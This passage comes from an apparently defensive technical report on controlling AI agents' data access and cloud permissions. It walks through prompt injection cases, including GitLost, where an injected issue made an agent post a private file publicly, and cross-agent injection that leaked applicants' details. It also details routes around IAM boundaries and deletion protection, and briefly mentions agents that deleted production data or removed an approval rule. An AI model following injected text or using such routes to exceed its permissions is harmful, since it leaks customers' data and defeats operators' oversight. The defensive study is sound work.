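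Row-level security alone leaves every column visible in the rows it returns. Ahmed therefore checks separately whether the user may access the customer, the area of the business, and the fields requested. Software outside the model should run all three checks. If two customers have similar names, the system should check permissions before it asks the user to choose between them, because the list of names can reveal a confidential customer.

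Ahmed tested these checks on 21 questions with four roles and two invented data sources. A version that ran each query directly broke the access policy seven times, and a version with the checks never did. On questions that both versions answered, both were 90% accurate. This is modest evidence, because the direct version had no access control. It suggests that the checks needn't make permitted answers worse, but not that they work better than row-level security.

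### Checking every step through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores things and the relationships between them, such as "orders report depends on orders table". Some retrieval systems start with a vector search and then follow the graph to related material. This can find relevant documents that share no wording with the question, but it can also reach documents that the permission filter is meant to exclude.

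Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested systems shared by several tenants (departments or companies whose documents must stay separate). The vector search checked permissions, but the graph search did not. In the slow-report case, the vector search might return a design note that the agent is allowed to read and that mentions a supplier, CloudCorp. The graph links CloudCorp to every document that names it, so the system can get from the note to another tenant's confidential incident report in two steps and add that report to the model's input.

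| Collection | Tenants | Searches that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented company documents | 4 | 95% |
| 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron | 5 departments | 70% |
| 887 sections of companies' annual reports | 4 industries | 9% |

Vector search alone, with the filter applied before ranking, leaked nothing in any of the three collections. Every leak through the graph took exactly two steps and required no planted document or attack. In the first collection, 334 of 350 ordinary questions caused leaks, and an average of 16 of the roughly 110 items passed to the model were forbidden. Thornton had deliberately included shared suppliers and staff in those documents. After Thornton removed these shared details, 93 of 100 queries designed to find leaks still caused them, because the software also linked documents through incidental details such as dates and sums of money.

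The percentages depend heavily on how Thornton set up the permissions. The emails and annual reports are real, but Thornton assigned the access restrictions, partly by searching for keywords, and the annual reports are public documents. Even the lowest rate, 8.5% per search, is serious for an agent that searches repeatedly, because ten independent searches would leak at least once about 59% of the time.

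Thornton's remedy is to check the tenant and sensitivity of everything the graph search reaches. This cut the leaks to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. As with Context Kubernetes, the absence of leaks is largely due to the setup, because the check removes exactly what the study counts as a leak. A more informative result is that, after the check, the model still received an average of 56 items for ordinary questions in the first collection, compared with 10 from vector search alone.

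The check also removes every shared name, such as CloudCorp, because shared names belong to no tenant. In Thornton's experiment, the check ran after the graph search finished, so permitted documents beyond CloudCorp stayed in the results. Thornton notes that stopping the search at each forbidden item would be faster, but with these labels it would also lose most of the permitted documents on the other side of a shared name. Thornton proposes a better design but didn't build it. It would record which tenants' documents mention each name. The search could then pass through a name that the agent's own tenant uses, and the system would check each document the search reached.

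When a knowledge base is stored as a graph, access rules need to cover relationships as well as documents, because the graph can reveal who dealt with whom. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes targeted attacks on systems that held Enron emails. One graph-based system leaked about 74% of both entities and relationships by the study's measures, while plain retrieval leaked almost none. The text of the original emails mostly stayed hidden.

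*Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) proposes rules of this kind for agents that manage mobile networks. The rules could give an agent access to a whole graph, part of one, or only certain relationships. In the example of the slow report, they could let the development agent read the part of the graph about the orders service and follow "depends on" links, but not links from an incident to the customers it affected.

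When an agent registers, it presents a certificate with its role and lists the resources it needs. The system combines the role, the agent's attributes and the requested relationships into a profile, then refuses any later query the profile doesn't cover. Unlike relationship-based access control, the system doesn't pass permissions from groups to their members, so two agents with the same role can have different access.

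The proposal comes from Ericsson and has no measured results. Its test for least privilege is too weak because it only rejects requests that use a wildcard to mean "everything". An agent could pass by listing every resource by name, although its role would still limit what it received. The penalty for a forbidden query is a more practical problem for software teams, because it ends the agent's session and deletes its profile. That may suit a network agent with a fixed job, but a development agent has to explore and will sometimes ask for things it can't have. A software team could keep the three levels of access and the check on every query, but refuse forbidden queries without ending the session or deleting the profile.

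## Controlling how retrieved information is used and written back

A search filter can keep forbidden documents out of a model's input. Read permission lets the agent see the remaining documents, but it doesn't control where the agent sends their contents, what those contents lead it to do, or whether it copies them into notes that other agents will read.

### Permission to read and permission to pass on

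Suppose the development agent is allowed to read the incident write-up that names other customers, because it needs to know why the report is slow. It then opens a pull request whose description names the customers affected by the last incident. If the repository is public, anyone can read those names, and if it is private, everyone with access to it can. The agent may also have put the names in a log or in its message to the database agent. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat reading a record, sending it to an outside service for processing, sharing it with another agent and releasing it outside the company as separate decisions.

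In July 2026, the security company Noma demonstrated a leak of this kind and named it GitLost. The target was GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which an AI agent carries out instructions that a team writes in plain language. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* describes the test, which Noma ran on its own repositories. The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a routine follow-up from a sales executive and included a request for a file in a private repository. Assigning the issue started the workflow, and the agent read the private file and posted its text as a public comment. Noma published the live run.

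Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, said that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait, according to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, but something also had to assign the issue to the workflow, and the workflow needed access to a private repository. An administrator can restrict a workflow to public repositories, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, which would leave it nothing private to post. The Next Web's statement that no code fix exists may therefore be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions in an issue, but not of the leak. GitHub Next also acknowledges that the workflows track data from private repositories but don't yet stop it from reaching unauthorized destinations.

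An agent can also disclose something that no single document contains. Suppose a design note gives the number of orders in each region, and the incident write-up says that one customer placed 40% of the orders in the north. The reports team is allowed to read both. Multiplying the two figures gives that customer's order volume in the north, which the company may have promised to show only to its account managers. Xu and colleagues count reconstructing protected knowledge in this way as disclosure.

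*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains small adjustments to a model's internal activations for each permission level, so that the same question and documents produce a fuller or more limited answer. On questions about healthcare records, two small models leaked restricted information in 0.0% to 2.5% of tests. This could be a useful second layer of protection, but 2.5% is too high for an agent that writes hundreds of messages. The method also requires training examples of what each level may reveal, and nobody can list in advance every conclusion an agent might draw.

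### Facts and instructions in the same text

GitLost began with a prompt injection, in which the agent treated text in an issue as an instruction. An attacker can easily set up this kind of attack without access to the agent, by putting instructions in something it will later read, such as a customer ticket, a wiki page or a software library's documentation. The text can sit there for months until a search returns it. A language model receives its user's request and the retrieved document as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

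Training makes models more resistant to injected instructions but doesn't guarantee that they will refuse them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks bypassed more than a dozen defenses based on training, prompting or detection. A company should assume that some injections will succeed, and so limit the harm they can cause.

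Agents would be much less useful if they ignored every instruction in a document. For example, the database team's runbook may say to take a backup before adding an index, and the development agent should know that. But permission to take the backup has to come from the ticket, from Maya or from company policy.

A company can authorize a source in advance to direct an agent within limits. Zhou and Zhang suggest, for example, that a workflow may follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. The list's authority then comes from that grant rather than from the agent having read it. The company also has to control who can edit the list, because anyone who can add an item can direct the agent.

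False information can do as much damage as a hidden command. If an attacker plants a note claiming that nobody uses a database column, an agent may delete the column even though the note contains no instruction to do so. *APPA* (2026) points out that a malicious source can still choose a false value from those a system allows.

### Notes that later agents rely on

Agents write to shared knowledge as well as read it, so a mistake can spread between them without an attacker, even when each agent acts sensibly on what it has read. Suppose the development agent never finds the billing team's note explaining why the slow report must include cancelled orders. It drops cancelled orders from the query, sees the report run faster, and writes on the team wiki that the report doesn't need them. The next agent finds this page and removes cancelled orders from another report.

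When an agent writes an attacker's text into a knowledge base, it also hides where the text came from. For example, an agent might summarize a customer's malicious ticket on the company wiki, making the ticket's instructions look like the company's own advice. Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to influence its later plans and actions. They found 42 studies whose main attack poisoned stored knowledge before retrieval, but only 4 whose main defense protected that knowledge or the record of its sources. These counts measure research attention, not the strength of the defenses, but they suggest that companies have few tested tools to choose from.

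Permission to search a knowledge base shouldn't include permission to change it. The development agent might have permission to add notes to the reports team's pages but not to edit runbooks, security policies or other teams' notes. Each note should record which agent wrote it, for which ticket and from which documents. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary can blend observations with an approval, so that a later reader can't tell what anyone approved. They propose linking each claim to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence.

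Someone other than the writing agent should review a note before other agents rely on it. GitHub already has parts of this arrangement. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes an agent that has read-only access and declares the changes it wants, which a separate component with write permission carries out. GitHub also ranks the content agents read by trust: merged code first, then content from owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and last from unknown accounts. A team sets the lowest level an agent may see, and GitHub removes anything below it before the model receives it. Maintainers can promote a single issue or comment with a label or an emoji.

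GitHub's ranking may not reflect a text's origin, however. GitHub Next explains that content from trusted bots counts as approved, and that the built-in list of these bots includes Copilot. If Copilot summarizes an unknown user's issue in a comment, the summary ranks higher than the issue under the published rules. All items in private repositories also count as approved, including anything an agent has copied there from outside. An agent's note should rank no higher than the least trusted source behind it, unless a person has reviewed the note.

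### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control applies this idea to every value an agent handles. Software labels data at its source, copies the labels to anything the agent makes from it, and checks them before an action takes effect. *SPA* (2026) traces the rules for secrecy to the Bell–LaPadula model and the rules for trustworthiness to the Biba model, both from the 1970s.

In one common version, the secrecy label lists who may read a value, and the trust label records whether it depends on an untrusted source. When an agent combines values x and y, the result gets these labels:

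readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trust(result) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

Suppose the development agent summarizes three documents for the slow report:

| Value | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design note | Reports, database and support teams | Trusted |
| Incident write-up | Reports and security teams | Trusted |
| Customer's ticket | Reports and support teams, the customer | Untrusted |
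| Summary of all three | Reports team | Untrusted |

Only the reports team is allowed to read all three sources, so only that team is allowed to read the summary. The agent can post the summary in the team's channel, but it can't include it in a public pull request or send it to the database agent, whose team isn't allowed to read the incident write-up. The agent also can't create a database replica on the basis of the summary, because that action requires trusted information and a customer wrote part of the source material. In each case the enforcement point stops the action or asks a person, without needing to determine whether the ticket contains an attack.

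The labels don't catch every inference. In the order-volume example, the reports team is allowed to read both sources, so it is also allowed to read the conclusion. Someone would have to add a stricter rule for that combination.

Many systems also use a looser rule for sending data. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, an agent may send data if every recipient may read it, or if only trusted information influenced the decision. The second condition lets a user share something confidential on purpose and still stops a prompt injection from sending it. But it doesn't stop the agent from sending confidential data by mistake. Without the customer's ticket, the summary would be trusted, and the agent could publish the customers' names. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) note that removing the second condition catches such cases but leads to more approval requests. The extra requests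 are justified for documents that name customers.

### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, tracks the sources of each value and keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two models. Suppose Maya asks for a summary of the incident. The planning model sees only her request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that fetches the write-up, has it summarized and sends her the summary. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps the write-up in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and whether policy allows the call.

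An instruction injected into the write-up can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the write-up to an outsider, because the program is already written. If the program takes an email address from the write-up, an attacker can still change that address, and the policy check has to catch the change.

A development agent usually reads an error message and then decides what to try next. CaMeL is less flexible because its planning model has to write every possible branch before it sees any results. FIDES, a Microsoft system from 2025, relaxes this restriction. Its planner can choose to read a hidden value, but everything it does afterwards carries that value's labels.

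Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in teams of agents, using 949 attack cases per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policy checks in these experiments, so the results show only the effect of separating planning from data, and adding policies could reduce task success further.

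Most of the drop in successful attacks came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much CaMeL helps current models. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes an attack.

All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent had job applicants' details fetched from a database and summarized, then asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but it pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database then made the notification agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

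Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by blocking any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attacks succeeded with this change, but it lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. The same weakness could also affect the slow-report case. If the development agent copies a customer's ticket into its request for an index, the database agent needs a way to distinguish the customer's words from the rest of the request.

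### Flowsh: labels for command-line work

Development agents do much of their work by running shell commands. CaMeL can check a call to an email tool because the tool's effects are known. But nobody can reliably tell from a command such as "run the tests" which files it will open or which servers it will contact. Kim and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, therefore built Flowsh to watch commands as they run.

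A command starts with the labels of everything the agent has already read. A monitor in the operating system records each file the command opens, a proxy records each server it contacts, and Flowsh adds their labels to the command's. The proxy checks every network request before it leaves, including requests that only read a web page, since a web address can carry data out. Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them, or asks the user if they break a rule. It also stores labels with the files, so an agent that later opens a summary inherits the restrictions on the summary's sources.

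Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and development tasks and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, three times each. They compared Flowsh with a sandbox that allowed every operation:

| Tasks | Approvals | Completed in the open sandbox | Completed with Flowsh | Requests per completed task, open sandbox and Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and development | None | 94.1% | 58.8% | – |
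| Office and development | Available | 96.1% | 88.2% | 6.7 and 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | None | 77.9% | 61.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench | Available | 77.5% | 67.8% | 9.7 and 0.4 |

The attack test was severe because it gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the model had read the malicious text. With no approvals, all 51 attacks succeeded in the open sandbox, and none of the 40 attacks against Flowsh succeeded.

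The lost work was concentrated in tasks that combined untrusted text with confidential data. Without approvals, Flowsh completed only 6 of the 27 runs of this kind, but it completed all 18 that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted text with public data. Approvals raised the 6 to 21. The slow report is this kind of task, since it combines a customer's ticket with an internal write-up. Some of the other losses have little to do with labels. On Terminal-Bench with approvals, 21 of the 86 failures occurred because Flowsh shuts down background programs when a command ends, which its developers could change.

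### Coarse labels, approvals and old copies

Systems like Flowsh restrict more than they need to because their labels are coarse. Flowsh gives each file one label and by default assumes that every input to a command affected every output. In the slow-report case, an agent that has read the incident write-up may be unable to send the database agent the sentence "Please add an index on customer ID", although that sentence reveals nothing from the write-up.

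In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how such labels spread through teams of agents, measuring the share of tool calls that introduced or ran under a high-secrecy label. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls among 20, routing messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive calls to only a few agents reduced the spread. They conclude that system design can't remove the problem and that companies also need ways to lower a label. That conclusion follows partly from their setup, in which labels could only rise, but the practical advice is good. For example, one agent could read the incident write-ups while another that never sees them writes to the database team.

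A person usually has to decide whether to lower a label, and people tire of making these decisions. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Their own results with approvals assume a perfect reviewer who rejects every action the attack influenced. They leave open whether showing people the labels leads to better decisions.

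Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests by letting a user vouch for data instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can check the email once rather than approve ten separate actions. On an office-work benchmark with OpenAI's o4-mini, their agent, Prudentia, needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. But if the user checks the email carelessly, the agent still treats everything in it as trusted. Vouching therefore suits short documents from known senders better than long threads that outsiders can edit. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no equivalent for releasing private data, because that decision depends on the recipient and the occasion.

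Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual figures overstate how much these systems limit what agents can accomplish. On the same benchmark, CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion by up to 30%, but that was relative to unprotected agents that could act without approval. Many commercial agents ask for approval before consequential actions. Compared with requiring approval for every such action, basic labels reduced the number of requests by a third with o3-mini and left task completion unchanged.

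Withdrawn access is harder to deal with. If the security team removes the reports team from the incident write-up's readers, the search service can refuse the next request, but the agent's summary may still be on the wiki. Labels stored with files help because the summary keeps its restrictions after the agent's session ends, but Flowsh's stored label lists the old readers until someone updates it. A company can reduce this problem by recording the source of each summary and looking up the source's current readers before an agent reads or sends the summary. This works only for copies in systems that make the check. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access can't recall information that a recipient already has, so the last useful check on a public comment or an email to a customer is the one made before release.

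## Authority to create and change infrastructure

The development agent in the slow-report case needs provisioning authority to create its replica of the production database. Provisioning authority is permission to create, change or delete infrastructure such as servers, databases and networks. Teams can put such changes through the merge gate by having agents request them in files, but the gate covers only some of the steps between the file and the running database.

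### From a file to a running database

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, databases and networks in files that a tool turns into real resources. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main approaches. With Terraform, a widely used tool, the file describes the result the team wants and Terraform works out the steps. With the Cloud Development Kit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), developers write a program in an ordinary language such as Python, and the program generates the description.

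If the agent asks for its replica through Terraform, the request goes through six steps:

| Step | What happens | Does the merge gate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The agent adds lines describing the replica to a file | Yes, before the file enters main |
| Plan | Terraform compares the file with its stored state and the real resources, then lists what it would create, change or delete | Only if the team makes the plan a required check |
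| Policy check | Software tests the planned changes against company rules | Only if the team makes it a required check |
| Approval | A reviewer accepts the change | Yes for the file, but not always for the plan |
| Apply | Terraform asks the provider to make the changes | No |
| Stored state | Terraform records which real database belongs to which lines | No |

A reviewer who reads only the Terraform file can miss that a change will delete a database. Some database properties can't be changed in place, so Terraform deletes the database and creates a new one. The pull request then shows one edited line, while the plan, Terraform's list of the changes it will make, includes the deletion. Reviewers should therefore see the plan as well as the file. The plan can go out of date between the merge and the apply step, so a team can save the plan, have someone approve it and apply exactly that plan.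 Terraform rejects a saved plan if the stored state has changed since the plan was created.

Creating a Terraform plan doesn't change infrastructure, but it can still do harm because Terraform needs credentials to read the real resources, and a configuration file can make it run other programs during planning. The planning step should therefore have only read access. The stored state also needs protection because it can contain database passwords in plain text.

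Teams can run some tests without touching the cloud. Tarasova and colleagues explain that the Cloud Development Kit produces a template listing the resources and their relationships, which tests can examine before anyone deploys it. Such a test can catch a database with the wrong permissions, but it can't detect that the real database holds customer data or that somebody has changed it by hand. Tarasova and colleagues also found that most open-source infrastructure projects lack comprehensive tests of their templates, so a passing check may mean very little.

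### Editing, applying and bypassing the files

Permission to edit an infrastructure file differs from permission to apply it. In the safest arrangement, the agent may propose edits, and a separate pipeline holds the credential that applies merged changes. The pipeline then acts as a deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, and the merge gate controls whose edits it applies. If the agent can also apply changes, it can delete every resource in the stored state with a single Terraform command, without editing any file.

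The pipeline's own credential is often too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and one vendor's analysis that found identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions have a purpose, such as restoring a database in an emergency. But an agent that can direct the pipeline may eventually use any of the unused permissions.

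An agent with cloud credentials can bypass the Terraform files and create the replica with one command. Coding assistants on a developer's computer usually take credentials from that computer, and AWS notes in its security guidance for agents that these are often administrator credentials. Terraform won't list the replica in later plans because it isn't in the stored state, and later edits to the files won't remove it.

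AWS partly addresses this problem with the MCP servers it runs for customers. One of them can carry out more than 15,000 kinds of request, according to AWS's post on managing access to these servers. The servers mark each request they pass on, so a company can let Maya delete a stored file but block her agent from deleting it through the server. If the agent runs the same deletion from a command line, the request carries no mark and the rule doesn't apply. Limiting Maya's own permissions works on both routes, but it restricts Maya too.

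Rules of this kind can stop working without anyone editing them. AWS used to have separate permissions for using its MCP server, which a company could deny to keep agents out. According to AWS's troubleshooting page, those denials no longer have any effect, and customers have to rewrite them using the newer marks. A company should therefore regularly try a forbidden action through each route to check that its rules still block it.

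An agent's own settings can also be infrastructure. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform where Terraform files define each agent's instructions, tools, secrets and resource limits. This design is sensible because colleagues can review a change to an agent's powers like any other change. But an agent that can apply those files can give itself new tools or secrets, which take effect when the next message starts the agent.

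### Why provisioning is riskier than changing code

Some infrastructure changes cannot be undone. A team can revert a bad code change with another commit, but deleting a database removes its contents, and restoring its definition in the configuration file creates an empty database. Agents have deleted production data.

Resources also cost money for as long as they exist. Suppose the replica costs $2 an hour and nobody notices it for 90 days:

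$2 × 24 × 90 = $4,320

A temporary resource can keep incurring charges after the agent has finished its ticket, and a duplicate created by a retried request would double the bill. The ticket should therefore give each temporary resource an owner and a deletion date, and software other than the agent should delete it.

Permission to create a resource can lead to customer data access, even if the resource itself contains no data. Suppose the agent creates a test server on a network that can reach the production database. Anyone who can log in to the server may then be able to connect to the database. If the server also runs under a role that can read stored files, everyone who can run commands on it can read those files too.

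Finally, an agent that can create identities or assign roles can create authority that nobody gave it. Parkinson and colleagues explain that AWS sorts actions into five classes and separates "permissions management" from ordinary writing. The distinction is useful because a write changes a resource, while a permissions change affects what someone can do to resources later. A development agent may need this power even to set up a small test server, since the server may need a role to write its logs.

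### Separate accounts and short-lived credentials

The simplest protection is to keep test and production in separate cloud accounts. An agent with broad permissions in the test account can build and destroy things there without affecting customers, unless someone has given it a way into production. If the agent copies the customer database into the test account, however, the separation doesn't protect the copy, which is subject to that account's weaker rules. In the slow-report case, the company should let the agent create test databases freely but require a different permission to copy anything out of production.

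Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If the agent's key expires after an hour, an attacker who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. Expiry does little against the agent's own mistakes, because an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds, as AWS points out. Anything the agent creates also remains after the credential expires. AWS's *Understanding permissions* separates the temporary limits on a delegated session from the long-term limits on roles created during that session. Without the long-term limits, an agent with access for an hour could create a role that works for years.

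AWS suggests narrowing the credential for each tool call. For example, an agent that needs to inspect a database assumes a role with a session policy, which reduces the role's permissions for that session only. In AWS's sample code, the agent's own program requests the narrowed credential, using the role it already runs under. This is safe if the model can only call fixed tools, but a model that can run shell commands in the same environment can request the credential again without the session policy. A separate component should hold the wider role and pass the agent only the narrowed credential.

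### A role, a boundary and an organization

On AWS, a role is an identity that a program or person takes on for a limited time. The role's policy grants permissions. A permissions boundary is another policy that limits what the role can do, and AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* says that it grants nothing by itself. An organization can add service control policies, which set maximum permissions for everyone in an account. AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that an action is blocked unless these policies allow it at every level from the top of the organization down to the account.

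Leaving an action out of a policy means that the policy doesn't allow it. A policy can also deny an action explicitly, and an explicit denial overrides every permission. The usual rule is:

allowed actions = (role's policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ organization's limits) − explicit denials

Suppose the company gives the development agent a role with broad database permissions and then restricts it:

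| Action | Role's policy | Boundary | Organization's limits | Explicit denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a small test database | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Allowed |
| Create a replica of the production database | Yes | No | Yes | None | Refused |
| Create a database in a region the company doesn't use | Yes | Yes | No | None | Refused |
| Delete a production backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |

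The boundary stops the replica even though the role's policy allows it. But if the agent may also create roles, so that its test servers can write logs, it could create a role with an administrator's policy and no boundary, then take on that role. Only the organization's limits would restrict the new role, and they allow the replica.

The company can prevent this with a condition. The agent may create a role, or attach a policy to one, only if the role has the same boundary as the agent. A sample rule from MindMesh Academy, a training site, applies this condition to creating roles and attaching policies. If B is the boundary, O the organization's limits and P2 whatever policy the agent gives the new role, then:

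allowed actions of the new role ⊆ P2 ∩ B ∩ O ⊆ B ∩ O

The agent can make P2 as generous as it likes. The replica isn't in B, so the new role can't create it either.

The condition has to be part of B itself. Suppose it appears only in the agent's own policy, while B allows role creation without conditions. The agent can then create a second role that has the boundary and an administrator's policy. The second role isn't subject to the agent's policy, so it can create a third role with no boundary. If the condition is in B, every role in the chain has the same boundary.

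Even then, the agent can create a role with permissions that its own role lacks. If the company removes replica creation from the agent's policy but leaves it in B, the agent can create a role whose policy includes it. The agent's policy therefore limits only what the agent can do directly. A company should judge the authority of an agent that can create roles by B ∩ O.

AWS's own example similarly lets an employee create a user with access that he lacks. An administrator, María, allows Zhang to create users if he attaches a required boundary to each one. When he forgets the boundary, AWS refuses the request, and it succeeds once he adds it. Zhang's own boundary doesn't allow access to file storage, but the one he attaches to new users does. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting Zhang with the storage. This may be fine for a trusted employee, but an agent that follows an injected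 instruction could use the new user's access at once.

### Ways around the boundary

The agent must not be able to edit the boundary or remove it from a role, and AWS's example explicitly denies both. An AWS workshop for developers is less careful. According to its instructions, a coding agent can write a policy that blocks destructive actions through the MCP servers and attach it to the participant's own role. An agent that can attach such a limit to the role it uses can probably remove it too, as Bashi AI's agents did with the approval rule.

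A boundary on new roles also doesn't restrict existing ones. If the agent can attach an existing administrator role to a server it creates, it can run commands there as an administrator. The company has to list which existing roles the agent may attach and stop it from changing who may take on the others. AWS's example leaves a similar gap because it lets Zhang create access keys and reset passwords for every user except María. If the account has another administrator, Zhang can create a key for that person and use it. A company that copies the example for an agent should remove those permissions or limit them to users that have the boundary.

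Some resources have their own policies, which can grant access that a boundary doesn't mention. According to AWS (2025), this happens when the resource's policy names the particular session making the request and the resource and session are in the same account. The organization's limits and any explicit denial still apply. In AWS's example, a user whose boundary doesn't mention stored secrets can still read one because the secret's own policy allows it. The company should therefore explicitly deny the actions it most needs to prevent.

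This could undo the protection in the slow-report case. Suppose the production database's password is a stored secret whose policy names the agent's session. The agent could read the password, connect to the database and copy its rows into a test database with ordinary queries. The boundary does not prevent this, because the agent never asks AWS for a replica and the database itself controls who can read its rows.

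Besides creating a replica, AWS can copy a database by restoring a saved snapshot as a new database or by rebuilding the database as it was at an earlier moment. A boundary that allows every database operation except creating replicas still allows both. A boundary that lists only the few operations the agent needs is safer, because it also excludes copying methods that nobody thought of. The agent can propose the replica in a pull request instead of creating it directly. If the company won't approve it, the agent can test on artificial orders or ask someone for a temporary exception.

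### Policy as code

Permission rules mostly specify who may perform which operation on which resource. Companies often have more specific rules, such as "no test database may contain production data" or "every database must be encrypted". Policy as code means writing these rules in a form that software can check.

Three policy tools are common. Open Policy Agent is an open-source rule engine that can check a Terraform plan or a single request. Sentinel, made by Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, can run after the plan and block the apply step if a rule fails. Cedar, a language created by AWS, is designed for access requests. Its rules permit or forbid a principal to perform an action on a resource, and a rule that forbids always overrides one that permits. For the replica, Open Policy Agent or Sentinel could inspect the plan and reject any new database in the test account whose source is in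 production. A Cedar rule could block the agent's call to a tool that creates databases.

These checks are particularly useful with agents because software applies them the same way to every pull request, however many there are. But a check on the plan doesn't cover a direct request to the provider. Some values in the plan may also be unknown until Terraform creates the resource, such as an address the provider assigns. A rule that looks for replicas will miss a restored snapshot, just as a badly written boundary would. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the rules in the same pull request they check.

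In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that applies such rules to agents' tool calls. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the service denies access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from materials such as runbooks and security standards. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, then finds conflicts and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before people approve a rule, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

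Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the agent's own software, either at a gateway or in a sandbox. The sandbox is promising for development agents because blocking network destinations could also stop an agent from calling the cloud provider directly from a shell. The service is still in preview, and AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems. Automated reasoning can prove that a rule has certain consequences, but not that the company wrote the right rule. For example, if the runbooks never mention restoring snapshots, the draft rules may omit it too.

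### Quotas and spending limits

A quota limits how much of something an account can have, such as databases or processor cores. If the agent's test account may have only three databases, the provider refuses a fourth, even if the agent is stuck in a loop. Limiting the number of databases doesn't directly limit the cost, because one large database can cost more than three small ones, but a policy can also restrict the permitted sizes. Quotas usually cover the whole account, so agents that share an account with people can use up the quota and prevent them from creating more resources.

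An AWS budget can send an alert or trigger an action, such as stopping servers, when spending passes a threshold. It reacts more slowly than a quota because billing data arrives hours after the spending. For an agent that creates expensive machines in minutes, a budget works best as a backup to quotas.

AWS also previewed a faster limit in December 2026, but it applies only to spending on AI models. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that a company can set a dollar amount for each user, group or role, and that once it is spent, requests stop before they reach a model. This would cap what the agent spends on model calls while investigating the slow report, but not the cost of a replica it has already created. Benkovich and Valkov also list the lack of hard spending caps among the Agyn platform's remaining limitations.

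### Deletion protection and backups

Many databases have a deletion-protection setting. While it is on, the provider refuses to delete the database. This is good protection against a single mistaken command but much weaker against an agent that tries to get around the refusal. If the agent has permission to modify the database's settings, it can turn the protection off and try again. The permission to change that setting should therefore belong to an identity other than the agent's.

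Terraform has a similar setting, "prevent_destroy", which makes it reject a plan that would delete the resource. But the setting is part of the resource's description, so if the agent removes the whole description from the file, this also removes the protection, and Terraform plans the deletion. The setting also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the database directly at the provider.

Backups make many deletions recoverable, as long as the agent can't delete them too. With AWS's managed databases, deleting a database also deletes its automatic backups unless the caller chooses to keep them. The company should keep copies in a separate account where the agent's identity has no permissions. AWS can also lock a store of backups. In the strictest mode, after an initial waiting period, not even an administrator can delete the backups before a set date.

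The encryption key needs the same protection, since nobody can read an encrypted backup without it. Even an intact backup doesn't include changes made after it was taken, and restoring it can take hours, during which customers may have no service. Restoring the production database also wouldn't undo a leak. If the agent exposed the replica to the internet, anyone who copied the customers' data would still have it.

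### Identities for agents from the cloud providers

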